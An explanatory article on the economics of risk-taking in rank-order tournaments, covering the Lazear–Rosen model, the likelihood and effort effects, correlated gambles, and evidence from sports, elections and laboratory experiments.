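# Risk-taking by contestants in tournaments: economic theory, the evidence, and competition between AI developers

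## Tournaments, prizes for rank, and what risk means in them

In economics, a tournament is a competition that rewards contestants for their rank rather than their output. Examples include races, sales contests and promotions inside companies. Most of the theory is about how hard people work when the prize goes to whoever comes first. But contestants often also choose between a steady course with predictable results and a gamble that may turn out very well or very badly. Rewards for rank can make the gamble attractive even when it is worse on average. Economists have studied this choice in mathematical models, in laboratory experiments and in records from weightlifting, golf and mutual funds. Some researchers have extended the reasoning to companies competing to build advanced AI.

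The United States faced such a choice in the final of the women's ice hockey tournament at the 2026 Winter Olympics, when Canada led 1–0 in the third and last period. The Americans could keep their goaltender, Aerin Frankel, on the ice and try to score with the usual number of attackers, or replace her with an extra attacker and leave the net empty. They replaced her, equalised with 2:04 left and won 2–1 in overtime (Canadian Olympic Committee, *Despite heartbreaking loss, Team Canada proud of each other*, 2026).

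One success does not show that the decision was sound. Asness and Brown (2018), in *Pulling the Goalie*, estimated the usual effects of this move using the 2015–16 season of the National Hockey League, the North American men's professional league. With both goalies in place, each team has a 0.65% chance of scoring in any ten seconds. When one team removes its goalie, its own chance rises to 1.97% and its opponent's to 4.30%. Over a hundred ten-second stretches, the team with the empty net would expect to score about two goals and concede about four. Yet a team that is one goal down near the end loses the game whether the final margin is one goal or two, so it has little to lose by conceding again and much to gain by scoring. Asness and Brown calculate that a team trailing by one should remove its goalie with 6:10 left, several minutes earlier than coaches usually did. Their rates are averages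 for men's teams of equal strength, so they are only a rough guide to an Olympic final.

### The Lazear–Rosen model

Lazear and Rosen (1981), in *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts*, supplied the model from which most later work starts. Two workers compete. The output of each is

q = μ + ε,

where μ is the part the worker controls and ε is luck, which is zero on average. Lazear and Rosen think of μ as investment in skill over a career; later writers usually call it effort. The worker with the higher output receives a fixed prize W₁ and the other receives a smaller fixed prize W₂. The margin of victory makes no difference to either payment.

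Effort is costly, and each further unit costs more than the last. Since an extra unit of effort brings in money only by raising the chance of winning, and winning is worth the gap between the prizes, a worker keeps adding effort until

cost of one more unit = (W₁ − W₂) × g,

where g is the amount by which one more unit raises the chance of winning. Only the gap matters here. Adding $1,000 to both prizes makes the contest more attractive to enter but does not make anyone work harder once inside it.

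Suppose that two workers are evenly matched and that each one's luck follows a bell curve with a standard deviation σ (the typical distance from the average) of 10 units. Then g equals 1/(2σ√π), or about 0.028, so one more unit of effort raises a worker's chance of winning from 50% to about 52.8%. If the prize gap is $10,000, that unit is worth about $280 to the worker, and its value rises in proportion to the gap. If the standard deviation of luck doubles, effort decides fewer of the contests and the value of the extra unit falls by half, so a firm that wants the same effort must double the gap.

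A worker's best level of effort depends on what the other worker does, so economists look for an equilibrium, which is a set of choices where no contestant can gain by changing only their own. The contestants might still all gain by changing together.

In the equilibrium of the Lazear–Rosen model, identical workers put in identical effort, so luck alone decides who gets the prize and each wins half the time. Workers still have a reason to put in the effort, because anyone who slackened would win less often. Lazear and Rosen add that such an equilibrium exists only when luck plays a large enough part. If it plays hardly any, a worker can win by putting in slightly more effort than the other, so no pair of effort levels is stable.

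The same reasoning applies to contests with many ranks. Drugov and Ryvkin explain in *Robust Tournaments* (2025) that effort responds to the gaps between neighbouring prizes, because a little more effort earns a contestant a larger prize only if it moves them past the next competitor.

### Why firms pay for rank

An alternative to a tournament is a piece rate, a fixed sum for each unit of output. Lazear and Rosen show that the two schemes produce the same effort when workers care only about their average income. The case for prizes therefore rests on practical matters, chiefly that it is often easier to judge which of two people did better than to measure how much each produced. Lazear and Rosen point to salesmen, whose output is easy to count and whom firms typically pay by the piece, and to executives, whose contribution is hard to isolate and who compete for promotion instead. They also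 use the idea to explain why a vice-president's salary may triple on promotion to president, although the person's skills have not suddenly tripled. On this account, the president's salary is a prize that motivates everyone who spends years competing for the job.

Ranking also removes the effect of shared luck on pay. If a recession cuts the sales of two branch managers from 100 and 95 to 80 and 75, a piece rate cuts both managers' pay, but their ranking stays the same. Workers who dislike uncertain income may prefer the tournament for that reason. A firm can get a similar benefit by comparing each worker with a peer group. *Reference Points, Risk-Taking Behavior, and Competitive Outcomes in Sequential Settings* (Nishihata and Otani, 2024) distinguishes this kind of pay from fixed rewards for rank. The distinction matters for risk because, when pay depends on a worker's distance from the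 peer average, a disastrous result reduces pay more than a slightly poor one does, whereas in a two-person tournament both results earn the loser's prize.

Lazear and Rosen's workers could do nothing about this, because the model gives them no control over how much luck affects their output. Lazear and Rosen acknowledge this limitation in a footnote and suggest that it makes no difference for workers who care only about average income. The assumption that contestants have no such control is doubtful for many real contests. Kräkel (2007), in *Optimal Risk Taking in an Uneven Tournament Game with Risk Averse Players*, gives the example of a firm deciding whether to introduce a new product before it sets its advertising budget, and more generally of contestants who may keep a standard technique or switch to an untried one.

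Once people have such options, a prize for rank rewards luck in a way that a piece rate does not. At $10 a unit, a worker who always produces 100 units earns $1,000, and a worker who produces 70 or 130 with equal chances earns $1,000 on average. But against a rival who is certain to produce 120, the steady worker never wins the prize and the erratic one wins it half the time. Hvide (2002), in *Tournament Rewards and Risk Taking*, found that letting workers choose their risk leads to too much risk and little effort. *Evidence gathering under competitive and noncompetitive rewards* (2024), a study of how people search for information under different kinds of pay, reports that in many models tournaments induce more risk-taking than comparable piece rates.

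### Mean, spread and skewness

"Risk" can refer to several properties of a gamble, and the theory depends on distinguishing them. A worker whose output is uncertain could choose any of the options below.

| Option | Possible outputs | Mean | Standard deviation | Skewness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 100 for certain | 100 | 0 | none |
| Mild gamble | 90 or 110, equal chances | 100 | 10 | none |
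| Wide gamble | 70 or 130, equal chances | 100 | 30 | none |
| Costly gamble | 60 or 130, equal chances | 95 | 35 | none |
| Long shot | 90 (nine times in ten) or 190 (one in ten) | 100 | 30 | positive |
| Rare disaster | 110 (nine times in ten) or 10 (one in ten) | 100 | 30 | negative |

The mean is the average result over many repetitions. The spread is how widely the possible results lie around the mean. Economists usually measure it by the standard deviation or its square, the variance. In tournament theory, "taking risk" means choosing a wider spread.

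Moving from the mild gamble to the wide gamble widens the spread and leaves the mean at 100. Economists call this a mean-preserving change, and theorists like it because it separates the effect of risk from the effect of doing better or worse on average. Real gambles seldom leave the mean unchanged. Removing a hockey goalie, like taking the costly gamble, widens the spread of the final score and also worsens the average.

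Skewness describes whether the extreme results lie mostly on the high side (positive) or the low side (negative). The long shot and the rare disaster have the same mean and standard deviation, but they suit different situations. A worker who needs 120 to win has a one-in-ten chance with the long shot and none with the rare disaster. A worker who needs only 105 still has a one-in-ten chance with the long shot, but a nine-in-ten chance with the rare disaster. So saying that a contestant "takes more risk" can be true but incomplete. Some recent models, including the one in *Choosing Your Own Luck* (Kim, Krishna and Ryvkin, 2025), let contestants choose the whole distribution of their luck along with their effort.

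### Convex prizes and interim rank

Prizes are convex when the steps between them grow towards the top of the ranking. If fourth place earns nothing, third $10, second $30 and first $100, the steps are $10, $20 and $70. Prizes of $0, $20, $40 and $60 rise in equal steps, so they are not convex. A winner-take-all contest, in which only first place earns anything, is the extreme case. The shape of the prizes determines how much a contestant gains by moving up compared with what they lose by slipping down, and so how tempting a gamble is.

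Lazear and Rosen note that Francis Galton asked in 1902, before tournament theory existed, how to divide prize money between first and second place. He proposed making the two prizes proportional to the expected leads of the first- and second-place finishers over the third. If performances follow a bell curve, the winner gets about three times as much as the runner-up.

Weightlifting has less formal convex prizes. *Interim Rank, Risk Taking, and Performance in Dynamic Tournaments* (Genakos and Pagliero, 2012) describes major championships in which the top three lifters receive medals and most of the publicity, and the gold medallist gets the largest share of the fame. Each lifter has six attempts and announces a weight before each one. A heavier weight is riskier because the lifter is less likely to succeed and the gap between success and failure is larger. Genakos and Pagliero note that,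 for realistic numbers, a risk-averse lifter who cared only about kilograms would turn down the heavier weight. A lifter may still want to attempt it to gain a higher place.

A contestant's interim rank is their position partway through a contest. If three lifters have totals of 150, 145 and 140 kg after an early round, the lifter on 145 kg is second. Interim ranks can change a lot. In the championships that Genakos and Pagliero studied, the average athlete's best and worst interim ranks within a single competition were 6.4 places apart.

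The leader is the contestant who is ahead when contestants choose how much risk to take, and the trailing contestant is the one behind. The favourite is the contestant more likely to win before the contest starts, because of ability, cost or a head start, so the other contestant, the underdog, can still be the leader at half-time.

### A taste for risk and a choice of risk

Everyday speech often doesn't distinguish a person's attitude to uncertain income from the uncertainty of the performance they choose. Economists call people risk-averse if they would rather have $500 for certain than an even chance of $1,000 or nothing, and risk-neutral if they are indifferent. These terms describe preferences about income, whereas a strategy's spread describes how much output varies, measured in goals or kilograms, for example. In a tournament, output affects income through rank, so "chosen risk is not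 identical with the players' income risks," as Kräkel writes.

Take a contest between two people with a prize of $1,000 for the winner and nothing for the loser. One contestant can play steadily and win 20% of the time, or play wildly, with no more effort, and win 35% of the time. A risk-averse contestant should play wildly. The possible payments are the same two sums either way, and the wild strategy gives a better chance of the larger one. In symbols, if P is the chance of winning and u(W) is how much the contestant values a sum of money W, the contestant wants to maximise

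P × u(W₁) + (1 − P) × u(W₂),

and this rises with P for anyone who prefers more money to less, however cautious. A timid person and a keen gambler in the same position would choose the same strategy, so a wild strategy is no evidence that the contestant enjoys risk.

Asness and Brown call removing the goalie in hockey an insurance move, because it makes the number of goals less predictable but lowers the chance of losing the game. At the 1980 Olympics, the Soviet Union fell behind the United States 4–3 with ten minutes to play, and its coach, Viktor Tikhonov, kept the goalie in the net to the end. By their reasoning, this was the riskier choice, though it looked cautious, because the risk that mattered was losing the game.

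Kräkel goes further, describing a case in which the more risk-averse of two contestants chooses the most extreme spread available. Kräkel supposes that each person values an income I at I − rI², where a larger r means a stronger dislike of risk. Suppose the winner's prize is 10 and the loser gets nothing. Winning is worth 9 to a person with r = 0.01, but only 6 to a person with r = 0.04. The second person therefore puts in less effort and becomes the underdog. An enormous spread then helps this person in two ways: it raises the chance of winning towards one half, and it removes the burden of effort by making effort pointless. Kräkel notes that the result need not hold for other formulas for valuing money.

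A contestant's attitude to risk matters more directly when a contest has more than two prizes. Suppose first place pays $100, second $50 and third nothing, and a contestant can either secure second place or take a gamble that ends in first or third with equal chances. Both options pay $50 on average, so a risk-neutral contestant is indifferent between them, while a risk-averse one takes second place. An observer who sees someone play safe in such a contest cannot tell from that alone whether the cause is risk aversion or the person's position in the ranking.

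## Why a trailing contestant gains from a wider spread of results

A contestant who is behind can have reason enough to gamble, whatever their attitude to risk. Suppose two people compete for a single prize, with one round left and one of them d points behind. Their scores in that round will differ only by luck, so the trailing contestant wins only if they outscore the leader by more than d points in that round.

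Take the trailing contestant's luck minus the leader's, and suppose that this difference follows a bell curve with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of s. Then

trailing contestant's chance of winning = Φ(−d/s),

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve (mean 0, standard deviation 1) that lies below x. Only the ratio d/s matters. Someone one point behind when s is 1 has the same chance as someone ten points behind when s is 10.

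With d = 1 and s = 1, the trailing contestant wins 16% of the time. The chance rises to Φ(−0.5), or 31%, when s is 2, and to 46% when s is 10. As s grows further, the chance approaches one half but never reaches it, because the one-point deficit matters less and less relative to luck but never disappears.

The wider spread also makes heavy defeats more common. When s goes from 1 to 2, the chance of losing by more than three points rises from about 2% to 16%. But the loser's prize doesn't depend on the margin, so this added risk doesn't hurt the trailing contestant.

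With two contestants, the leader loses whatever chance of winning the trailing contestant gains from a wider spread, so in the same example the leader's chance falls from 84% to 69%. Economists call this direct effect of spread on the chances of winning the likelihood effect. With several rivals, a small lead may not be worth protecting, because one of them may well get lucky. In the model in *Strategic Mutual Fund Tournaments* (Chen, Hughson and Stoughton, 2025), how much the leader of a large field protects its position in the final period depends on the size of its lead, while everyone else takes as much risk as possible.

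Neither contestant controls s alone. If their luck is independent, then

s² = σ_T² + σ_L²,

where σ_T and σ_L are the standard deviations of the trailing contestant's and the leader's own results. Suppose both are 0.71, which makes s equal to 1. To raise s to 2 without help, the trailing contestant must raise σ_T to 1.87, more than two and a half times its old value. The leader can cut σ_L to zero by playing with perfect steadiness, but that still leaves all of the trailing contestant's luck in the contest.

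### How general the effect is

Kräkel, Nieken and Przemeck (2008), in *Risk Taking in Winner-Take-All Competition*, derive the effect for any distribution of luck that is symmetric around zero, not just a bell curve, provided that more risk moves some of the probability from the middle towards the extremes. They plot a contestant's chance of winning against their advantage in effort. The curve passes through one half where the efforts are equal, and a wider spread flattens it around that point. The favourite is to the right of the point and the underdog is the same distance to the left, so flattening the curve lowers the favourite's chance of winning and raises the underdog's by the same amount.

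A larger standard deviation does not always help a trailing contestant. For example, a contestant might be five points behind a leader whose score does not vary. With a gamble that adds or subtracts ten points with equal probability, the standard deviation is 10 and the contestant wins half the time. Another gamble adds 100 points one time in ten, subtracts 100 one time in ten, and otherwise changes nothing. Its standard deviation is about 45, but the contestant wins only 10% of the time. The trailing contestant needs a higher probability of scoring above the leader, and the standard deviation is a good guide to that only when the possible gambles have distributions of similar shape.

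The limit of one half on a trailing contestant's chance of winning also depends on results being spread symmetrically around their average. The "rare disaster" gamble in the earlier table averages only 100 units, but it gives a worker who needs 105 a nine-in-ten chance of success. A trailing contestant who can choose the shape of the gamble may therefore prefer one that usually brings a narrow win and occasionally a disaster.

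### Gambling for resurrection

Political scientists and economists use the phrase "gambling for resurrection" for contestants who take a poor gamble because they will probably lose otherwise and a heavier defeat would be little worse for them. Kräkel, Nieken and Przemeck apply it to the 1996 American presidential election in *Risk taking and investing in electoral competition*, a later version of their study. Robert Dole trailed Bill Clinton by 41% to 52% in Gallup's polls. He promised tighter immigration laws and changes to the Constitution. Clear positions like these are risky because they attract voters who agree and repel those who do not.

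The example is suggestive at best. Barack Obama took a clear position on health care in 2008 while leading John McCain by 55% to 44%. Kräkel and colleagues can also explain this by the effort effect (the influence of risk on how hard the candidates then campaign), but neither case gives much support to a theory that explains bold positions by both leaders and trailing candidates.

Their laboratory experiment gives better evidence. One player, either the favourite or the underdog, first chose high or low risk. Both players then chose high or low effort, and effort cost the underdog more. In one pair of treatments, the researchers set the prize and the costs so that, whatever the risk, the favourite should work hard and the underdog should not. Any effect of risk would then come through the chances of winning.

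This can happen with the numbers used above. Suppose that high effort by the favourite alone gives a one-point lead, and that the prize is $100. The effort raises the favourite's chance from 50% to 84% when s is 1, and from 50% to 69% when s is 2, so it is worth $34 in the first case and $19 in the second. At either value of s, high effort is worthwhile for the favourite if it costs the favourite less than $19, and is not worthwhile for the underdog if it costs the underdog more than $34.

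In these treatments, favourites very often chose low risk, as the theory predicts. Underdogs' preference for high risk was clearer than in the treatments where risk should also have changed effort. Kräkel and colleagues suggest that the choice was easier because players did not have to work out how the gamble would affect the next stage. That seems plausible, and it means the result tests the likelihood effect under favourable conditions.

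### Gambles that cost something

If a gamble also costs c points on average, the trailing contestant's chance becomes

Φ(−(d + c)/s).

With d = 1, a gamble that raises s from 1 to 2 but lowers the average result by half a point gives the trailing contestant a chance of winning of Φ(−0.75), or 23%. The chance would be 31% if the gamble didn't lower the average, and 16% if the contestant played steadily. If the gamble lowers the average by a full point, the chance is 16%, the same as from playing steadily.

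More generally, a gamble that raises the standard deviation from s₁ to s₂ pays only if

c < d × (s₂/s₁ − 1).

If a gamble doubles the standard deviation of a trailing contestant's result, it is worth taking as long as it lowers the average result by less than the deficit. A contestant half a point behind should give up less than half a point on average, while one three points behind could give up almost three. A leader should refuse such a gamble even if it doesn't lower the average. This explains why removing the goalie in hockey can be sensible for a team only when it is losing.

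Grund, Höcker and Zimmermann (2010), in *Risk Taking Behavior in Tournaments*, studied the 2007–08 season of NBA basketball and measured risk by the share of shots that teams took from three-point range. Teams that were behind took more of these shots. In the vast majority of cases the change was inefficient, and it raised the chance of winning only for teams that were a long way behind. The condition would imply this result if the extra three-point attempts reduced a team's average points by a similar amount whatever the score. Trailing teams took more risk, as the theory predicts, but most of them seem to have started too early.

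### Why the gain is largest at middle distances

The contestants who are furthest behind do not necessarily gain the most from a gamble. The table shows how the chance of winning changes when s rises from 1 to 2 with no loss of points on average. The last column gives the average loss, in points, at which this gamble would stop being worthwhile.

| Deficit (points) | Chance with s = 1 | Chance with s = 2 | Gain (percentage points) | Break-even cost (points) |
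|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 31% | 40% | 9 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 16% | 31% | 15 | 1 |
| 1.4 | 8% | 24% | 16 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 2% | 16% | 14 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.1% | 7% | 7 | 3 |

The gain is greatest at a deficit of about 1.4 points. A contestant who is only slightly behind already wins almost half the time, so a wider spread can add little. One who is three points behind has plenty of room to improve, but is seldom lucky enough to overcome the deficit even with the wider spread.

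Where the peak lies depends on the gamble. To find it, one looks for the deficit at which falling slightly further behind would reduce both chances by the same amount. For bell curves, this gives

d² = 2 ln(s₂/s₁) / (1/s₁² − 1/s₂²).

A larger increase in spread helps most when a contestant is further behind. If s rises from 1 to 4 instead of from 1 to 2, the gain in the chance of winning peaks at a deficit of about 1.7 points instead of about 1.4, and the peak gain is about 29 percentage points.

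The peak affects behaviour when a gamble takes a fixed amount of money or time, rather than points, for instance to buy new equipment or learn a new technique. Suppose the winner receives $1,000, the loser receives nothing, and the gamble costs $100 whether it succeeds or fails. The gamble is worth buying only if it raises the chance of winning by more than ten percentage points, which in the example happens for deficits between about 0.55 and 2.5 points. Contestants closer to the leader have too little to gain, and those further behind will probably lose even if they gamble. Risk-taking would therefore rise and then fall with distance behind the leader. Genakos and Pagliero found an inverted U of this general kind among weightlifters.

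Which trailing contestants should gamble depends on the gamble's drawbacks. If it has none, all of them should choose the wider spread, however hopeless their position. If it lowers their average score, only those far enough behind for the gamble to be worth the lost points should take it. If it requires a fixed amount of money or effort, only those a moderate distance behind should take it. The likelihood effect is the same in all three cases, so a finding that desperate contestants play safe does not refute it unless the gamble had no drawback.

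In the experiment by Kräkel and colleagues, choosing high risk was free, so underdogs should always have chosen it, but they chose it more often when their disadvantage in the cost of effort was larger. The researchers explain this by saying that people rely more on luck as their situation becomes more desperate. This is a reasonable account of how people feel about a gamble, but it is not part of the model, and it gives no reason to expect desperate people to keep gambling when they have to pay.

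### Correlated gambles and the leader who copies

The calculations so far treat the two contestants' luck as unrelated, but often it is related. Two fund managers may buy the same shares, or two firms may bet on the same technology. In a sailing race between two boats, the leading crew often turns whenever the other crew does, a tactic called covering, so that both boats meet the same wind. Whether the wind is good or bad, it affects both boats alike, so the leader stays ahead.

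A game with a coin shows what this does to the incentives. The leader is five points ahead. Each contestant can play safe and score nothing more, or gamble and either gain or lose ten points. They choose at the same moment. One toss of the coin decides the result for anyone who gambles, so the two gambles are perfectly correlated. The trailing contestant's chances of winning are:

| | Leader plays safe | Leader gambles |
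|---|---|---|
| Trailing contestant plays safe | 0% | 50% |
| Trailing contestant gambles | 50% | 0% |

If both gamble, they gain or lose together and the leader stays five points ahead. If only one gambles, the coin decides the contest. The leader therefore wants to match the trailing contestant's choice, and the trailing contestant wants to avoid a match. The trailing contestant does equally well by gambling while the leader plays safe or by playing safe while the leader gambles.

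No fixed pair of choices is an equilibrium, because one contestant would always want to switch. Both therefore have to be unpredictable. If the leader gambled 70% of the time, the trailing contestant could always play safe and win 35% of the contests. The leader does best by gambling exactly half the time, which limits the trailing contestant to winning 25% of contests whatever they do. By the same reasoning, the trailing contestant also gambles half the time. Their choices then differ in half the contests, and the trailing contestant wins half of those, or a quarter overall.

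In this game, each contestant gains a lot from seeing the other's choice before deciding. A leader who sees the trailing contestant's choice will copy it and never lose. A trailing contestant who sees the leader's choice will do the opposite and win half the time. Secrecy therefore helps whichever contestant would otherwise have to move first.

Most gambles are partly related. Let ρ be the correlation between the two contestants' gambles, where 1 means that they always succeed or fail together, 0 means that they are unrelated, and −1 means that one succeeds exactly when the other fails. In this coin game's equilibrium, each contestant gambles with probability 2/(3 + ρ), and the trailing contestant wins with probability 1/(3 + ρ). If the coins are unrelated (ρ = 0), each contestant gambles two-thirds of the time and the trailing contestant wins a third of the contests. If the coins always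 land opposite ways (ρ = −1), both contestants always gamble and each wins half.

The leader often gambles when the coins are independent, although a leader with bell-curve luck would want as little spread as possible. If only the trailing contestant gambles, the leader loses half the time. If both gamble, the lead survives whenever the coins give the same result, which is half the time, and the leader loses only when their own coin fails and the other succeeds, which is one time in four.

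The size of the lead also matters. If the leader were 15 points ahead and the stakes were still ten points, a successful gamble by the trailing contestant would not be enough on its own to close the gap. The leader could guarantee a win by playing safe, and would have no reason to copy the trailing contestant.

Nieken and Sliwka (2010), in *Risk-taking tournaments*, modelled this kind of contest for every possible degree of correlation between the contestants' gambles. Two contestants choose simultaneously between a safe and a risky strategy, and one may start with a lead. Their choices depend crucially on both the correlation and the size of the lead. In a laboratory experiment, most of the subjects' behaviour matched the model's predictions quite well. Brookins, Brown and Ryvkin (2016), in *Peer Information and Risk-taking under Competitive and Non-competitive Pay Schemes*, cite the experiment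 as evidence that shared luck may complicate the link between ability and risk-taking. The common rule that weaker contestants gamble and stronger ones play safe is therefore unreliable when the available gambles are highly correlated.

A leader need not copy a gamble in full. With correlated bell-curve luck, the formula for the spread becomes

s² = σ_T² + σ_L² − 2ρσ_Tσ_L.

Suppose the trailing contestant is one point behind and has chosen a standard deviation of 2, and the correlation ρ between the two contestants' gambles is 0.8. If the leader takes no risk, s is 2 and the trailing contestant wins 31% of the time. If the leader also chooses a standard deviation of 2, that chance falls to 21%. The leader's best choice is ρ times the trailing contestant's standard deviation, or 1.6, which lowers the chance to 20%. This risk makes the leader's own score much less predictable, but it helps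 the leader because it makes the gap between the two scores, which determines the winner, more predictable.

A leader's large risk can be consistent with the theory, because the leader may be copying the trailing contestant's gamble to protect its lead. To tell this from recklessness, one has to know whether the two gambles are similar. Basak and Makarov (2011), in *Strategic Asset Allocation in Money Management*, study this question for two risk-averse fund managers who compete to attract investors' money. When one manager is well ahead, the equilibrium combines chasing the other's investments with moving away from them, much as the coin game would suggest. When their performances are close, the two managers gamble in opposite directions.

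## When contestants choose effort as well as risk

A trailing contestant gains from a wider spread of possible results if nothing else changes. But contestants often decide how hard to work after seeing how much luck will matter. Jacober and Santos-Pinto, in *Less Risk, More Effort*, give the example of Formula 1 teams, which choose a cautious or radical car design before the season and then decide how hard to push the car in each race. Firms in a research race may likewise pick a technology first and set their budgets after learning what their rivals picked.

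Economists model this as a game with two stages. Each contestant chooses a spread, both see the choices, and then each chooses an effort. Economists solve the game backwards, first finding the effort that would follow each pair of spreads and then the spread each contestant would want. Besides the likelihood effect on the chances of winning, the spread now has an effort effect, because it changes how hard both contestants will work and what that work costs them.

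### Why equal contestants may both gamble

Suppose two equally able people compete for a prize of $1,000, and e units of effort cost $10 × e². Each can play steadily or gamble. The standard deviation s of the difference in their luck is 4 points if both play steadily, 6.3 if one gambles and 8 if both do. When s is 4, one more unit of effort raises a contestant's chance of winning by about ten percentage points, which is worth $100. Each therefore stops at five units, where a further unit would cost $100. When s is 8, the extra unit is worth only $50, so each stops at 2.5 units.

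| | Effort by each | Cost to each | Average earnings after cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both play steadily | 5.0 | $249 | $251 |
| One gambles | 3.2 | $99 | $401 |
| Both gamble | 2.5 | $62 | $438 |

Each contestant wins half the time in every row because the two always put in equal effort. Each still gains by gambling, whatever the other does, because both then work less. A contestant who plays steadily against a gambler gains just as much as the gambler. Kräkel compares this to collusion, since both contestants keep the same chance of winning the prize and save most of the effort. Whoever put up the prize to get them to work is worse off.

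Hvide reached this result in *Tournament Rewards and Risk Taking*, where equal contestants take as much risk as they can. Hvide proposes giving the top prize to the contestant with the "most moderate" output instead of the highest. For example, a firm might reward whoever comes closest to a demanding target. A contestant who took large risks would often overshoot or fall short, and one who made little effort would usually fall short, so contestants would do best by working hard and taking little risk. Hvide suggests that this may explain why some workplaces have norms that seem to favour mediocrity. The remedy would suit a factory better than a research contest, because the sponsor of a research contest wants an exceptional result and would have to deny it the prize.

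The collapse of effort depends on each contestant seeing the other's risk. Suppose both are gambling and one secretly switches to steady play. An extra unit of effort is then worth about $63 to that contestant and costs $50, so they gain by working harder while the rival does not respond. Mutual gambling is therefore not an equilibrium when contestants cannot see each other's risk.

In the model of Kim and colleagues, contestants choose effort and risk at the same time. They can add any gamble that leaves their average output unchanged and never takes their output below zero. With the prize and costs used here, each would put in five units of effort and then choose a gamble that makes every output between 0 and 10 equally likely. Against such a rival, a contestant with an average output of five wins half the time and one with an average of six wins 60% of the time, so an extra unit of effort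 is always worth $100. Contestants take a great deal of risk but still work, because only effort can raise their average output.

A larger standard deviation doesn't always weaken the reward for effort, either. *How noise affects effort in tournaments* (Drugov and Ryvkin, 2020) compares two patterns of luck on a scale from −1 to 1. Values near zero are the most common in the first, which has a standard deviation of about 0.41, while values near the two ends are the most common in the second, which has a standard deviation of about 0.71. With two or three equal contestants, they make the same effort under both patterns, and with four or more they make *more* effort under the wider one. This happens because extra effort changes the result only when scores are close, and two contestants' luck can be as close at the ends of the scale as in the middle. Drugov and Ryvkin show that more luck reliably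 lowers effort, for any number of equal contestants and any prizes, only if it moves every pair of percentiles at least as far apart as before, and some pairs further. Stretching a bell curve does this, so the usual result holds for the bell curves in the example.

### When one contestant has a lead

Kräkel and Sliwka (2004), in *Risk Taking in Asymmetric Tournaments*, give one contestant a head start of d points. If effort costs k × e²/2, then both contestants choose

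e = (prize gap / k) × φ(d/s) / s,

where φ(x) is the height of the standard bell curve at x. In the example, the prize gap divided by k is 50. The leader and the trailing contestant work equally hard because a unit of effort by either one shifts the margin by the same amount.

Kräkel and Sliwka show that effort is highest when s equals d, so a wider spread can lower or raise it. If the lead is small compared with luck, adding luck makes effort matter less. If the lead is large and luck plays little part, the leader will almost certainly win and neither contestant has much reason to try. More luck gives the trailing contestant a better chance, so both try harder. In the example, doubling s from 4 to 8 lowers effort when the lead is below 5.4 points and raises it when the lead is larger.

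The trailing contestant gambles in every row of the next table. The last two columns show the leader's average earnings, after the cost of effort, from playing steadily and from gambling as well.

| Lead (points) | Effort by each, both steady | Effort by each, both gamble | Leader earns by playing steadily | Leader earns by gambling too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 2.5 | $401 | $438 |
| 1 | 4.8 | 2.5 | $466 | $489 |
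| 4 | 3.0 | 2.2 | $670 | $643 |
| 8 | 0.7 | 1.5 | $877 | $818 |

A leader who is one point ahead should gamble, because the effort this saves is worth more than the lost chance of winning. Once the lead exceeds about 2.4 points, protecting it is worth more than saving effort. When the prize is larger relative to the cost of effort, contestants would work harder without the gamble, so a leader with a small lead gains more from gambling.

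Kräkel and Sliwka also find a case in which both contestants choose low risk. When the lead is large, a gamble by the trailing contestant would prompt the leader to try harder, and both would end up putting in more effort. With a large enough prize, the trailing contestant therefore prefers not to gamble. This case looks less solid. In the example, with a lead of eight points, it requires a prize above about $5,200. At that level, the effort given by the formula would cost the trailing contestant about as much as their chance of winning is worth, so they would do better not to try at all, and the formula would no longer describe an equilibrium.

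### When the contestants work unequally hard

A head start leaves the two contestants' efforts equal. Efforts differ when one contestant values the prize more, or finds effort cheaper, and this is the kind of contest that Kräkel studied in the paper on risk-averse players. The favourite then wins more often because they work harder. For bell-curve luck, a slightly wider spread raises both efforts if

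favourite's effort − underdog's effort > s,

and lowers both if the gap is smaller than s. With s at 4 points, for instance, a little more luck makes both contestants work harder if the gap is five points and less hard if it is three. The reasoning is the same as for a head start, but here the lead comes from effort and so can itself change with the spread.

A wider spread makes any given gap in effort matter less, which helps the underdog. But if it also leads the favourite to work much harder, the gap grows, which helps the favourite. The second effect can outweigh the first, so that a wider spread raises the favourite's chance of winning. Kräkel calls this a reversed likelihood effect.

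An artificial example shows how this can happen. Suppose the underdog puts in no effort because it is too expensive. If both contestants play steadily, their luck is equal half the time, and the favourite wins with any effort at all. The rest of the time, the difference in their luck is equally likely to take any value between −10 and 10 points. If either contestant gambles, the difference always varies in this way. An extra point of effort then raises the favourite's chance of winning by 5 percentage points instead of 2.5, so a favourite who pays $3.125 × e² for e points of effort will put in eight points instead of four. The favourite wins 90% of the time with the gamble and 85% without it.

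If only the chance of winning mattered, the favourite would want the gamble and the underdog would want steady play. But the favourite's five extra percentage points are worth $50, and the extra effort costs $150. Both contestants therefore choose steady play, which Kräkel shows can be an equilibrium.

The reversal requires a gamble that changes the shape of the distribution. If luck follows a bell curve and effort costs rise with the square of effort, as in these examples, the gap in effort never grows as fast as s, so stretching the curve always lowers the favourite's chance of winning. An underdog who prefers low risk is therefore possible in theory but should not normally be expected.

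### An experiment with a challenger and an incumbent

Kräkel and colleagues ran their experiment on 720 students in Cologne. One player chose the risk, and then both players chose their effort. Kräkel and colleagues call the first player the challenger and the other the incumbent, but the students saw neutral labels. The winner received 100 talers, worth €10. High effort added one point to a player's score. The challenger chose whether luck would range from −2 to 2 points (low risk) or from −4 to 4 (high risk). High effort therefore raised a player's chance of winning by 25 percentage points under low risk, which was worth 25 talers, and by 12.5 percentage points under high risk, which was worth 12.5 talers.

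The researchers used three pairs of effort costs, each chosen to isolate one reason for the favourite's choice of risk. When effort costs the favourite 8 talers and the underdog 24, both should work under low risk, but only the favourite should under high risk. High risk then raises the favourite's chance of winning from 50% to 62.5% by making the underdog give up, which is the discouragement effect. When effort costs 22 and 24 talers, both should work under low risk and neither under high risk, so high risk simply saves effort. Costs of 8 and 60 give the pair of treatments described earlier, in which only the likelihood effect applies. The challenger was the favourite in three treatments and the underdog in the other three.

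| Effect tested | Effort cost, favourite / underdog | Favourites choosing high risk (theory) | Underdogs choosing high risk (theory) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discouragement | 8 / 24 | 33% (all) | 59% (all) |
| Saving effort | 22 / 24 | 52% (all) | 49% (all) |
| Likelihood | 8 / 60 | 32% (none) | 73% (all) |

Players' choices fitted the theory best in the last row. Their stated willingness to take risks in general did not predict their choices.

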